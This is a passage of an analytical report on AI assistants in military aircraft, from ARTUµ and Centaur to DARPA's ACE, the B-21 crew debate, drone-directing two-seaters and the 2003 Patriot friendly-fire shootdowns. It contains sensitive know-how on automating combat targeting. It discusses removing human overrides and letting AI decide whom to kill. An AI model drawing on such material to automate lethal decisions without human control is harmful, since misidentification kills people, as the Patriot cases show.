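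Speed is a much stronger reason to automate jamming than to automate missiles. A radar can change its signal in a fraction of a second, faster than a person could press a button. A mistake is also less final, although jamming the wrong signal can reveal the aircraft's position or leave the strike aircraft exposed. But a Growler with four people aboard would need the same software, because adding people wouldn't make the crew react fast enough.

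## AI in single-seat aircraft: the U-2, the Gripen E and the German Eurofighter

The software that runs the F-35's sensors mostly follows rules that engineers wrote. In December 2020 the US Air Force flew a U-2, a spy plane with one pilot, with software running the radar that had learned its task by practising in simulation. The pilot still flew the aircraft. In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab let learned software fly a Gripen E fighter through mock combat while the pilot supervised and fired.

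### The U-2 pilot who shared a radar with software

The U-2 took off from Beale Air Force Base in California on a practice reconnaissance mission. According to the U.S. Air Force's *AI Copilot*, the software had to find enemy missile launchers during a simulated missile strike. Its developers called it ARTUµ, after the robot R2-D2 in *Star Wars*. The pilot flew the aircraft and watched for hostile aircraft, handing control of the sensor to ARTUµ after take-off. ARTUµ was also responsible for "tactical navigation", which the Air Force did not explain. Since the pilot was flying, it presumably meant working out where to search. Futurism reported that the software never controlled the flying or any weapons.

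The Air Force's U-2 laboratory built ARTUµ from µZero, a program best known for playing chess and Go. Such programs use reinforcement learning, in which software tries an action, receives a score for the result and gradually adjusts itself to score higher. The Air Force said ARTUµ had practised in more than half a million simulated runs. William Roper, then the Air Force's head of acquisition, put the number at more than a million, according to Aviation Week's *AI Co-pilot Demo On U-2 Points To Future Applications*. Neither figure is a good measure of skill, because software may learn less from a million similar runs than from a few thousand varied ones.

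The radar had to divide its time between searching the ground for launchers and searching the sky for aircraft. As an invented example, suppose a full ground search takes 40 seconds of each minute and a full air search takes 30. Together they need 70 seconds, so one must be cut short by 10. A full ground search would leave 20 seconds, enough to search two-thirds of the sky, while a full air search would leave 30 seconds, enough to search three-quarters of the ground.

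In the test, ARTUµ settled these conflicts "with no pilot override", as Roper put it in a passage quoted by Breaking Defense. An Air Force spokesman said the team had deliberately left out a manual override to "provoke thought and learning in the test environment". Without an override, the software did not have to wait for the pilot's consent, in line with the speed argument. But this also left the pilot responsible for spotting enemy fighters with a sensor that the software could take away.

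Roper called ARTUµ "the mission commander, the final decision authority" in a column quoted in The Hill's *Air Force uses AI on military flight for first time*. This overstates its role, because ARTUµ decided how to use one radar while the pilot still controlled the aircraft and could presumably have turned back.

The Air Force also did not give the software access to the receivers that pick up enemy transmissions. Crews often use these to decide where to point the radar, so Aviation Week thought the restriction might have hurt ARTUµ's performance, but at this stage the Air Force cared more about winning the pilot's trust. The opponent was another algorithm, and no enemy used countermeasures to fool the software.

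The Air Force said that the pilot and ARTUµ achieved the mission's objectives, but did not say how many launchers they found or missed, or how long they took. It also gave no figures for the same pilot working alone. Mark Gunzinger of the Mitchell Institute, an airpower think tank, welcomed an AI "guy in the back", but told Breaking Defense that the announcement did not contain enough information to show what limits the software had worked under.

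The Strategist based its case for an AI back-seater on this flight, writing that AI "dramatically reduces the aircrew's workload". The flight only weakly supports that claim, because the Air Force published no measurement of workload. The U-2 also normally flies with one person, so ARTUµ took over some of the pilot's tasks, not those of a second crew member. The mission lasted two and a half hours and was much slower than a fight between jets.

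### Germany's successor to the two-seat Tornado ECR

Germany intends to use AI in the Eurofighters that will replace its two-seat Tornado ECR. The Tornado finds enemy air-defence radars and fires missiles at them, and its weapon systems officer does much of the electronic work. In 2023 the German parliament approved the conversion of 15 Eurofighters for this role. Saab is to supply the equipment that detects and locates radars. The German company Helsing is to supply AI that analyses radar signals during the flight and quickly works out how the aircraft should protect itself.

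In 2019 Airbus, which is converting the aircraft, showed an early concept with a second seat and separate mission displays. The version that Germany approved appears to have one seat, although its seating is less well documented than its equipment. If so, Germany is doing without the specialist that the US Navy kept in the Growler's back seat.

As with the Growler's jamming, the speed of modern radars is a good reason to automate self-protection. But self-protection is only part of the job of the Tornado's second crew member. Someone also has to decide which radar to attack, when to fire and whether the strike aircraft can safely continue. In a single-seater these decisions fall to the pilot, who is also flying. When parliament approved the conversion, the aircraft was due to be ready by 2030. As of December 2026, there is no service record to show whether one pilot can manage.

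### Centaur flies the Gripen E

Helsing also developed Centaur, the software that flew the Gripen E. Saab (2025) announced three flights, the first on 28 May 2025, funded by Sweden's defence procurement agency. The flights simulated combat beyond visual range, in which pilots cannot see each other and use radar and long-range missiles.

The pilot switched on Centaur in flight, and the software then controlled the aircraft's manoeuvres, using data from the Gripen's sensors to approach the opponent and evade threats. When the aircraft reached a position to fire, Centaur cued the pilot, who fired a simulated missile. Helsing (2025) said a safety pilot could take back control at any time. The Gripen E has only one seat, so the same person had to supervise the software, respond to its cues and be ready to take over.

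Shephard's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* reports that the first two flights took place "via a simulator" and that the pilot followed the software's commands, but Saab and Helsing both say that Centaur itself controlled the aircraft. The first two flights may have used a simulated opponent, which would explain part of the discrepancy.

Helsing designed Centaur to do more than it did in these flights. *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E with Helsing’s Centaur AI* (Felstead, 2025) lists Centaur's inputs as the mission plan, the rules of engagement, sensor data and tasks from commanders. Besides flying the aircraft, the software can engage targets and coordinate with other aircraft over data links. If an air force allowed it, Centaur could therefore leave the pilot with much less to do.

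Centaur learned by fighting itself in simulation. In his 2025 presentation *AI on wings*, Peter Nilsson, who runs Saab's Advanced Programs unit, described a weekly cycle. Helsing trained a new version for three or four days, which gave it about 30 years of virtual flying. Saab then tried it in a Gripen simulator and reported what needed to improve. Nilsson said the project started on 1 January and Centaur flew less than five months later.

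The Gripen's design made this speed possible. *Sweden Demonstrates Artificial Intelligence in Gripen E Air Combat Trials* (Donald, 2025) explains that Saab keeps the mission software separate from the software that the aircraft needs to fly safely, so it can change one without retesting the other. An air force could therefore correct a weakness in an assistant within weeks, though updates can also break functions that pilots rely on, as they did on the F-35.

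### What the Gripen flights showed

On the third flight, on 3 June, Centaur fought a Gripen D flown by a human pilot. The testers varied the starting distance, speeds and angles of approach. An airborne early-warning aircraft gave each side targeting data, according to TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025). In some runs the testers cut off the data from commanders to see how Centaur would perform without it.

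Nilsson's presentation gives the only published score. He answered "Who won?" with "50/50…in May", and wondered what the score would be after another 150 years of virtual training. He did not say how many fights this covered. If Centaur had won five of ten fights, for example, its true chance of winning could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 81 percent. The date is also puzzling, because the flight against the Gripen D took place in June. He may have been speaking loosely or including fights in the simulator.

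A score from these flights would also reflect differences between the aircraft. The Gripen D is an older model with a different radar, so a draw does not mean that the software and the human were equally good. The Gripen D has two seats, but neither company said whether a second person was aboard and helping the pilot, so the trial cannot be read as a contest between one person with AI and a crew of two.

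Helsing said that Centaur already had "human-level capabilities" for controlling aircraft in complex missions. Marcus Wandt, Saab's chief innovation officer and one of the test pilots, said it was no longer "a given" that a human would win. Both companies hope to sell the technology, and Saab owns 5 percent of Helsing, according to Breaking Defense's *In first, Saab tests AI-enabled combat capability on Gripen jets*. A roughly even score would still be impressive for software that had been in the aircraft so briefly.

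Johan Segertoft, who runs Saab's Gripen business, argued for using an agent like Centaur in a crewed aircraft. He said the pilot would remain the commander and would have "a lot of free brain power" for other things. Jennings's *Saab, Helsing progress Project Beyond to equip Gripen E with AI* also describes the project as part of a wider effort to reduce pilot workload. But the companies published no workload ratings. A safety pilot who has to watch the software closely may have little attention to spare, so the flights did not test whether Segertoft is right.

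Saab has since developed its own agents. On 3 November 2026 it announced that they had been flying on the Gripen E since 2025 (Felstead, 2026, *Saab unveils its AIFPA, working with its own AI agents*). Singsit (2026) reports in *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* that they too controlled the aircraft in fights beyond visual range. According to Shephard's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems*, Saab is aiming for possible operational use within months.

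Helsing is also preparing Centaur for an uncrewed aircraft, the CA-1 Europa, which was due to make its first flight in 2027. An agent that can fly a fighter well enough to help a lone pilot is a large step towards a fighter with no pilot. In September 2026 Helsing said that Centaur had outwitted human pilots several times in simulated fights, according to n-tv's *Helsings Drohnenjet düpiert in Simulation menschliche Piloten* (2026).

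### DARPA's plan for software to fly while the human runs the fight

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) started from the idea that software should handle the details of manoeuvring while a human makes the larger choices, such as the overall strategy, the targets and the weapons. Moscioni (2025) quotes DARPA's description of this division in *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen*. DARPA mainly had in mind a pilot who directs several uncrewed aircraft, but the same division could apply inside one cockpit.

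ACE used dogfights (close-range air combat) to develop the software and build pilots' trust in it. In the AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020, eight companies' programs fought each other in simulation, and the winner then beat an experienced F-16 pilot decisively. However, the simulation was artificial, and the software did not have to find its opponent.

DARPA next moved to the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified for experiments. In September 2023 AI flew it in a mock dogfight against a crewed F-16, with a pilot aboard in case something went wrong. In May 2024 AI flew it with Frank Kendall, then Air Force Secretary, aboard, pursuing a crewed jet at more than 550 miles an hour (about 885 kilometres an hour) (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). Kendall had therefore seen AI fly a fighter at first hand before he argued in 2026 for letting AI decide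 whom to kill.

In July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that AI was also flying ordinary F-16s converted under the VENOM programme. A kit connects the AI to the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software, and the pilot can switch between human and AI control. The kit makes it easier to repeat tests in several aircraft, which was impossible with the X-62A because only one exists.

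| | U-2 with ARTUµ | Gripen E with Centaur | DARPA's ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who flies | Pilot | Software | Software |
| What the human mainly does | Flies and watches for hostile aircraft | Supervises and fires when cued | Chooses the strategy, targets and weapons |
| Can the human overrule the software? | Not on the use of the radar | Yes | Yes, in the test aircraft |

The Army's helicopter count suggests that software that flies the aircraft should help a lone pilot more than software that runs a radar. But handing over the flying also exposes the pilot to the out-of-the-loop problem.

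ACE's division of work between human and software is also easier to keep in a dogfight than at long range. In a dogfight, a human can choose the target and let the software manoeuvre into a firing position. Beyond visual range, manoeuvring is a large part of the strategy. Turning away may save the aircraft from a missile, but it can also point the radar away from the target and leave the aircraft's own missile without guidance. Software that decides when to turn is deciding how much risk to take. Centaur made that decision in the Gripen, so it took over some of the judgement that ACE meant to leave to the human.

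### Combat beyond visual range

Long-range combat also changes the speed argument. Two jets that start 20 to 60 nautical miles apart (37 to 111 kilometres) and approach each other at a combined 600 metres per second would meet in one to three minutes. Missiles cut the time available, and a crew evading one may have only seconds. But a crew of two would often have time to discuss the first moves, while crews in the Army's 20-second helicopter fights hardly did.

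The distances in this example come from a Brazilian simulation in *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2026), which describes software trained for fights between two pairs of F-16s. The software chose a heading and speed about every five seconds and held them in between, so that it would commit to a manoeuvre. A practised crew could not talk through a decision every five seconds for long, but it would not need to, because the pilot can make most of the turns without discussing them.

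The experiment also shows how much depends on how the software is scored. The main score rewarded the team for pointing at the enemy while the enemy pointed away. For each pair of one friendly and one enemy aircraft, the software took the number of degrees the enemy pointed away from the friendly aircraft, subtracted the number of degrees the friendly aircraft pointed away from the enemy, and divided the result by 180. If the friendly aircraft pointed 10 degrees away from the enemy and the enemy pointed 100 degrees away from it, the score was (100 − 10) ÷ 180, or 0.5. The software averaged this over all the pairs and added a smaller reward for using the advantage at speed.

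In early trials, the software scored each aircraft separately, which led them to pursue conflicting goals and leave their formation uncovered. With a shared score, the aircraft learned to support each other, and Brazilian fighter pilots who watched recordings recognised tactics from their own training. The score did not include the probability that a missile would hit, but Dantas and colleagues plan to add it.

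The simulation by Dantas and colleagues was simpler than real combat in other ways. All the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, and the opponents followed fixed rules, so the software may have learned to beat predictable enemies. When the software controlled both friendly aircraft, each received information about the whole fight. The researchers checked the results against pilots' opinions and used no real flight data.

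Saab's flights went further, with real aircraft, real sensor data and a human opponent. Cutting off the data from commanders tested how Centaur performed with missing information, but an enemy may also supply false information. Suppose a missile can reach 50 kilometres, and an enemy aircraft 58 kilometres away uses a jammer to appear only 48 kilometres away. Software that relies on the radar's reading will cue the pilot to fire, and the missile will fall short. In its announcement of the flights, Saab mentions no jamming or decoys. Classified trials may have included them, but no public result shows how an agent performs against an enemy who is trying to deceive it.

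DARPA's next programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), covers combat beyond visual range and will use the VENOM F-16s. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes AI dogfights within visual range as routine and combat at longer range as the next step. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who was managing AIR when DARPA announced the July flights, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it in the confusion of modern war. Over 12 to 24 months, the programme will expand from single-aircraft flights to tests with several aircraft, according to Shephard's *US pushes AI-controlled F-16s towards multi-aircraft autonomous combat*.

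Saab is keeping a two-seat version available while it develops these agents, the Gripen F, which had first flown by the end of August 2026. Newdick (2026), in *Saab's Gripen F Two-Seater Takes To The Air For The First Time*, suggested that the aircraft could be especially relevant for operations with drones, which would give the person in the back seat new work.

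## Aircraft that keep a second person: the B-21 and the J-20S

In July 2026 the US Air Force decided that its new stealth bomber, the B-21 Raider, would carry two pilots. For much of the previous year it had been considering a proposal to replace one of them with a weapon systems officer. Both plans kept two people in the cockpit but differed on whether the second should mainly share the flying or mainly run the sensors and weapons. China, Russia and South Korea have been developing two-seat fighters, partly to give the person in the back seat a new job, directing drones.

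### Bussiere's proposal

On 15 August 2025, General Bussiere, then head of Air Force Global Strike Command, recommended to the Air Force's leaders that the B-21's crew be one pilot and one weapon systems officer. This reversed an earlier plan for two pilots. The Aviationist's *B-21 Raider Plan Could See Second Pilot Replaced with WSO* (2025) compares that earlier plan with the crew of the B-2, the older stealth bomber. Bussiere based his recommendation on his list of six skills, only one of which was flying.

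This reasoning shares its premise with the overload argument, but Bussiere gave the extra work to a human specialist. TWZ thought this made sense for an aircraft that will also gather intelligence, jam radars and perhaps control drones, because it would be difficult to train every pilot in all of this. The B-21 has room for only two people, so a weapon systems officer would have replaced one of the pilots. The older B-1 and B-52 bombers don't require this choice because they carry two pilots and at least two other crew members.

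The published part of Bussiere's memo does not mention an AI copilot. TWZ inferred that the bomber must already have a high degree of automation, and pointed to a 2015 Pentagon document that required it to be able to fly with or without a crew. If TWZ is right, software would have taken over part of flight-path management and left mission management to a person. But the Air Force has not confirmed that the B-21 has such software.

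### Flights of 37 hours

The most practical objection to a single pilot was the length of some flights. B-2s flew for about 37 hours to bomb Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 and return to Missouri, and the longest B-2 mission lasted more than 44 hours. On these flights, one pilot can sleep on a cot while the other flies. According to Sandboxx's *B-21 may be the first bomber in history with an AI copilot*, both must be awake and in their seats for the attack and for every refuelling, which may happen as often as every few hours.

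A second pilot lets the crew take turns resting on a long flight. Suppose a 37-hour flight includes six hours of refuelling, two hours around the target and an hour for take-off and landing, and that both pilots are needed for those nine hours. They can divide the other 28, which gives each up to 14 hours to rest. If only one of the two crew members can fly, that pilot cannot rest unless software flies the aircraft.

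These figures are invented, and real crews get less rest than such a schedule allows. Targets often change after take-off, so the crew has to enter new coordinates and sometimes plan a new route. Mel Deaile, who flew the 44-hour mission in 2001, described reviewing target folders, timing and fuel on the way. Flight surgeons have often given B-2 pilots stimulants to keep them awake.

The Aviationist thought the weapon systems officer would almost certainly have to fly for part of the mission, which would require much more training than flying only in an emergency. Sandboxx suggested that an AI copilot could fly while the pilot slept, but somebody would have to decide when to wake the pilot, who would then be slow to take over. Sandboxx also suggested replacing the weapon systems officer with a second pilot on the longest missions, but those crews would lack the specialist Bussiere wanted.

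A second pilot can also take over if the other is incapacitated. Software could reduce part of this risk. TWZ noted that some commercial aircraft can already land themselves in an emergency.

The B-21 will carry nuclear weapons, and National Security Journal objected that autonomy conflicts with the American doctrine of keeping a human in the loop for nuclear missions. This is a strong objection to letting software choose a target or release a weapon, and to flying a nuclear mission with nobody aboard. It is a weak objection to Bussiere's proposal, which put two people in the cockpit and did not include having software make those decisions.

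### The decision to keep two pilots

The U.S. Air Force's *Air force announces B-21 Raider crew complement*, published on 9 July 2026, states that a two-pilot crew "optimally supports the aircraft's mission profile". The service chose this crew after an analysis that it has not published. The announcement mentions long flights in heavily defended airspace but does not explain how they affected the decision. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Confirms Two-Pilot Crew For B-21 Raider* (2026) suggests that the likely reasons were rest, redundancy and the workload during refuelling and attacks, which is a reasonable interpretation but the magazine's own.

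Cost may also have mattered. General Stephen Davis, Bussiere's successor, had said in January that the Air Force had the same debate about the B-2. It chose two pilots for the B-2 partly because the aircraft was so expensive and so few were being built, according to *USAF Decides Against Flying B-21 Raiders With Just One Pilot* (Trevithick, 2026). The Air Force plans to buy at least 100 B-21s, so it could absorb the loss of one more easily than the loss of a B-2, though each B-21 is still very valuable.

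The decision makes staffing harder. ClearanceJobs says 100 B-21s need 350 pilots. If that figure assumes two pilots in each crew, Bussiere's plan would have cut it to about 175. Exchange Monitor's *B-21 to have two pilots instead of one in pilot transition program* notes that the Air Force already has a significant shortage of pilots. Choosing a two-pilot crew despite the shortage suggests that its leaders valued the second pilot highly.

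To fill some of the seats, the Air Force will send selected weapon systems officers and combat systems officers to pilot training. Air Data News interprets this as a sign that the aircraft's systems now do these officers' old job, but the Air Force's statement calls keeping their tactical and combat experience "imperative", which suggests that the service wants people who can do the mission work and also fly. The B-2 is a precedent. Its pilots originally needed experience as a navigator or weapon systems officer, though the Air Force later dropped that requirement.

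The B-21 decision is therefore poor evidence that software can replace a weapon systems officer or that it cannot replace a pilot, since the Air Force published no test of either claim. Trevithick noted that the service could still consider flying the bomber with one pilot later.

### What is known about the J-20S

China's J-20S is a two-seat version of the J-20 stealth fighter. The state-owned manufacturer, Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), confirmed its existence in November 2024. *Twin-seat J-20S stealth fighter to be unveiled* (Zhao, 2024) quotes the company's list of roles: air combat, precision strikes on land and sea targets, battlefield monitoring, electronic jamming and tactical command. The company's spokesman said it could also team up with uncrewed aircraft. The J-20S led a J-20 formation in Beijing's military parade in September 2025.

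AVIC's list describes the whole aircraft. The more detailed accounts of who does what come from commentators:

- Song Zhongping, a retired officer, expected the usual pilot in front and weapons operator behind. He thought the aircraft could act as a small early-warning platform and guide drones to targets.
- Fu Qianshao, a former air force researcher, expected the person in the back to run electronic warfare or coordinate attacks by the jet and its drones. In Zhao (2025), in *Sky's no limit*, he argues that "a single pilot would be too busy" to do these jobs in combat as well. He also suggested a backup set of flight controls in the rear cockpit.
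- Wang Mingliang, speaking on state television in November 2026, gave the rear-seater the job of managing drone formations, assigning targets and coordinating several aircraft, as reported by Li (2026), in *China’s state media gives key details on China’s upgraded J-20A, J-20S*. The pilot would concentrate on flying and air combat.

State media chose to publish these accounts, which gives them some weight, but none of the three men was presenting a test result or an official crew manual. The simplest explanation for a second seat is training, and Janes pointed out that China usually reserves the letter S for trainers. A trainer can also be a combat aircraft, so the letter does not rule out a combat role.

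In *The Rapid Evolution of China's Air Power* (2025), Moriki Aita, an analyst at Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes a concept in which AI helps the person in the back seat of the J-20S process information and control several drones at once. The J-20S would stay well behind while the drones entered the most dangerous airspace. If China intends to use the aircraft this way, it expects that directing drones will require both AI and a second crew member.

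China has shown some of the equipment needed to direct drones from a J-20S. *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV* (Newdick, 2026) reports that in November 2026 state media promoted the GJ-11, a stealthy attack drone, and its teaming with J-16 and J-20 fighters. But *State media new footage offers rare, multi-angle look at GJ-11 drone* (Global Times, 2026) credits the hit in the drone's first live-fire strike to two trained drone operators, not to a fighter crew, so the strike is not evidence that the second crew member in a J-20S can direct an attack while the pilot fights.

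### Two-seaters in Russia and South Korea

Russia flew its own two-seat stealth fighter, the Su-57D, for the first time on 19 May 2026, in a 40-minute test of its handling. The manufacturer, United Aircraft Corporation, says it is developing the aircraft for pilot training and as a flying command post for crewed and uncrewed aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *Twin-Seat Sukhoi Su-57D Performs First Flight* (2026). In www1.ru's *Two-seat Su-57D gained new capabilities for combat operations* (2026), the chief test pilot, Sergey Bogdan, said unit commanders could observe a battle from the back seat and instructors could use it to supervise students.

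Many observers expect the second crew member in Russia's two-seat Su-57 to direct the S-70 Okhotnik, a large combat drone. Newdick (2026), in *Russia’s New Two-Seat Su-57 Felon Takes Its First Flight*, calls this a possibility and notes that Russia has already linked the drone to single-seat Su-57s. He also expects the second seat to reduce the aircraft's stealth and performance.

The two-seat Su-57D may have more to do with exports than with crew workload. Its manufacturer developed it on its own initiative, and the company's chief executive said it would help foreign sales. The Russian analyst Ruslan Pukhov thought it was probably aimed at India, which had asked for two seats when India and Russia were planning a joint fighter.

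South Korea builds its KF-21 fighter with one or two seats. The two-seater began as a trainer, but Korea Aerospace Industries (KAI) proposed using it to control drones from the early 2030s, Australian Defence Magazine reported. Asian Military Review's *Korea’s Young Hawk is Growing Up* says KAI planned to start with a smaller jet, the FA-50, whose back-seater would control two drones between 2025 and 2027, and then to develop a larger combat drone for the KF-21. Kadidal's *ADEX 2023* describes a KAI concept with four uncrewed fighters and three or four smaller drones for each KF-21.

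South Korea also plans a jamming version, the KF-21EJ, with an electronic warfare officer in the back seat, according to Defence Security Asia's *South Korea Unveils KF-21EJ Escort Jammer to Break Enemy Air Defenses*. The American Growler divides the work the same way. This arrangement is much better proven than commanding drones from the air, which South Korea has yet to try in a KF-21.

### The American case for one pilot and several drones

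The US Air Force intends its collaborative combat aircraft to work with single-seat fighters, including the F-35. It cannot add a back-seater to them without a redesign, so it has a strong reason to make the drones easy to command. Sandboxx describes three ways to do this. A tablet or simple voice commands would let the pilot give orders more quickly. Computers on the drones would turn a simple order into a series of actions, even if the link to the fighter failed. An AI copilot in the fighter would do the routine flying while the pilot managed the battle.

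How many drones a pilot can direct depends on how long each order takes to give and how long a drone can work before it needs another. Suppose each order takes 10 seconds and keeps a drone busy for two minutes. Four drones then take up 40 seconds of every two minutes, or a third of the pilot's time, and eight take up two-thirds. If each order keeps a drone busy for five minutes, eight drones take up 80 seconds of every five minutes, or just over a quarter of the pilot's time.

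The workload can rise well above the average. If an unexpected enemy appears and all eight drones need new orders, the last one waits 80 seconds while the pilot is also trying to survive. A second crew member could start giving the orders immediately and leave the pilot free to fly. Software could instead let the pilot give the whole group one 10-second order, which is faster than either person could order the drones one by one. But the pilot would then have less control over each drone and might not know which ones had misinterpreted the order.

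More capable drones would also help a crew of two, so they do not justify a single seat on their own. The American approach works only if one pilot can handle the remaining work while also flying and fighting, and Chinese commentators assume that one pilot cannot. Experiments could settle this by giving the same drones to a lone pilot and to a crew of two, but the best-known American flight test was not designed to make that comparison.

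### A battle manager in an L-39

Lockheed Martin and the University of Iowa tested airborne command of AI-controlled jets in 2024. A human "battle manager" aboard an L-39, a small jet trainer, used a touchscreen to assign targets to two L-29 jets, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Demonstrates Airborne Battle Management of AI-Controlled Aircraft* (2024). AI flew the L-29s by sending commands to their autopilots, and the two jets worked together to defeat two mock enemy aircraft with simulated sensors and weapons.

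This was Lockheed's third such test and the first in which a person supervised the AI in real time. It showed that someone in the air could choose the targets and leave the manoeuvring to software. Lockheed named shorter "data-to-decision timelines" among its aims, but it did not publish timings or workload ratings, or report how often the manager had to correct the AI.

The company also did not say whether the battle manager was flying the L-39. The aircraft has two seats, so someone else could have been flying while the manager used the touchscreen. If so, the test was closer to the arrangement commentators expect in the J-20S than to a lone pilot's job in an F-35. Managing two drones against two opponents is also easier than managing the larger groups under discussion.

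### Pilots in the Munich simulators

Axel Schulte's group at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich has studied the lone pilot's problem for more than a decade. In *Single-Seat Cockpit-Based Management of Multiple UCAVs Using On-Board Cognitive Agents*, Gangl, Lettl and Schulte (2013) proposed giving each uncrewed aircraft software to cooperate with the others, so that the pilot of a single-seat fighter could manage several. In the group's simulator tests, pilots guided three of these aircraft as a team and completed every mission. However, the automation, which was deliberately extensive, sometimes left the pilots with too little to do and was not adaptable enough.

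That result complicates the overload argument, because a pilot with too little to do risks the out-of-the-loop problem. The group's later designs let the pilot choose how much to delegate, from one task for one aircraft to a broad task for a team.

In November 2019 the group began a new round of tests in its jet simulator, with two German Air Force pilots in each of four weeks, according to the University of the Bundeswehr Munich's *MUM-T testing in the jet simulator "Pilot-in-the-Loop"* (2019). Schwerd and Schulte reported from the Munich simulator that pilots chose a high level of automation when time was short and took closer control to improve a plan the software had made. This fits the speed argument. The pilots also had "very high trust" in the drones. Whether that trust was justified depends on how often the drones were wrong, and pilots who delegate because they are short of time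 also have the least time to check for errors.

A smaller experiment measured whether pilots knew where their drones were. In *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025) put five professional military helicopter pilots in a single-seat attack helicopter simulator. The pilots averaged 2,265 hours of helicopter flying. Following written instructions, each pilot touched a map to give drones 44 tasks, such as flying to a point, scouting or attacking a target. The number of drones rose gradually to seven.

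From time to time the pilot received an instruction to look at a particular drone. Cameras tracked the pilot's eyes, and the researchers measured how long the gaze took to settle on the right symbol after leaving the instruction. A pilot who knew where the drone was would look almost straight at it instead of having to search.

| Drones in use | Responses measured | Median time to find the drone | Standard deviation |
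|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 0.48 s | 0.66 s |
| 3 | 7 | 0.80 s | 0.23 s |
| 4 | 6 | 0.54 s | 0.40 s |
| 6 | 16 | 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| 7 | 14 | 0.67 s | 0.71 s |

Shillig and colleagues had expected pilots to keep track of five to seven drones, but concluded that awareness seemed to decline above two. Pilots sometimes looked first at the wrong drone, often one they had just been using. In one case, a pilot looked at three other points on the map before finding the right symbol half a second later.

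The results are too weak to support a limit of two drones, because none of the differences was statistically significant. A gap as large as the one between two and three drones would arise by chance about one time in six if the number of drones had no effect. The times also don't rise steadily, since pilots found a drone faster with four in use than with three. Because the number of drones increased during the session, the pilots had more practice by the time they used seven, which could have hidden a larger decline in performance. Shillig and colleagues blamed insufficient training for some very slow responses with two drones.

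A delay of a third of a second matters mainly if it means that the pilot has lost track of a drone and may send the wrong one to attack. The experiment did not measure such mistakes, and it covered only the drones' positions, not their fuel, weapons or planned actions. The pilots also did not have to fly the helicopter while keeping track of the drones, as a lone pilot in combat would, so their job was probably easier than it would be in the air.

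## Automated weapons under time pressure: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Pilots in the Munich simulator delegated most when time was short. The US Army's Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft, shows how delegating under time pressure can go wrong in combat. Its designers automated it because some attacks come too fast for people to handle. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Investigators have published far more about the decisions behind those shootdowns than air forces have about pilots who work with AI assistants.

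### Two ways to fire a Patriot

When a Patriot's radar detects an object, the software classifies it and shows a symbol to a crew in a control van. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if the crew authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless the crew stops it.

The automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s that was meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who has worked on air defence for more than 35 years, explains that the mode suited Patriot less well because Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly. Early studies found Patriot's software too "brittle" to use automatically against aircraft, meaning that it handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode.

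The Army began using the automatic mode in combat in 1991, against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which left too little time for people to work through each step. In 2003, Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. But crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

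### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

At 2.48 a.m. local time, a two-seat RAF Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The system sent the object an electronic identification query and got no reply. The crew believed it was under attack and fired, hitting the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, says both airmen died instantly. The ministry's *Operations in Iraq* names them as the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams.

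The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, partly because of its flight path and partly because it did not reply to identification signals. The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a Tornado starting its descent met them. The inquiry listed other evidence that could have corrected the mistake.

| Evidence | Why it did not help |
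|---|---|
| Encrypted identification reply | The Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power |
| Unencrypted identification reply | The battery had not loaded the codes |
| Wider picture of the airspace | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States |
| Later changes in the flight path | The crew fired before they occurred |
| Knowledge of Iraq's weapons | Neither the software's criteria nor the crew's training focused on them |

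A loss of power might have prevented both kinds of reply, so the missing codes may not have mattered, although the inquiry thought they increased the risk. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software would have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Patriot crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US investigators found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

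The sources disagree about how long the crew had. The British inquiry puts it at about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds. They may have measured from different points. The inquiry had witness statements and the Tornado's data recorder, so its figure is probably the better guide to the total time. If so, the crew had time to talk briefly but little new information to discuss.

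### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an extra check before Patriot fired again. They left the system in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

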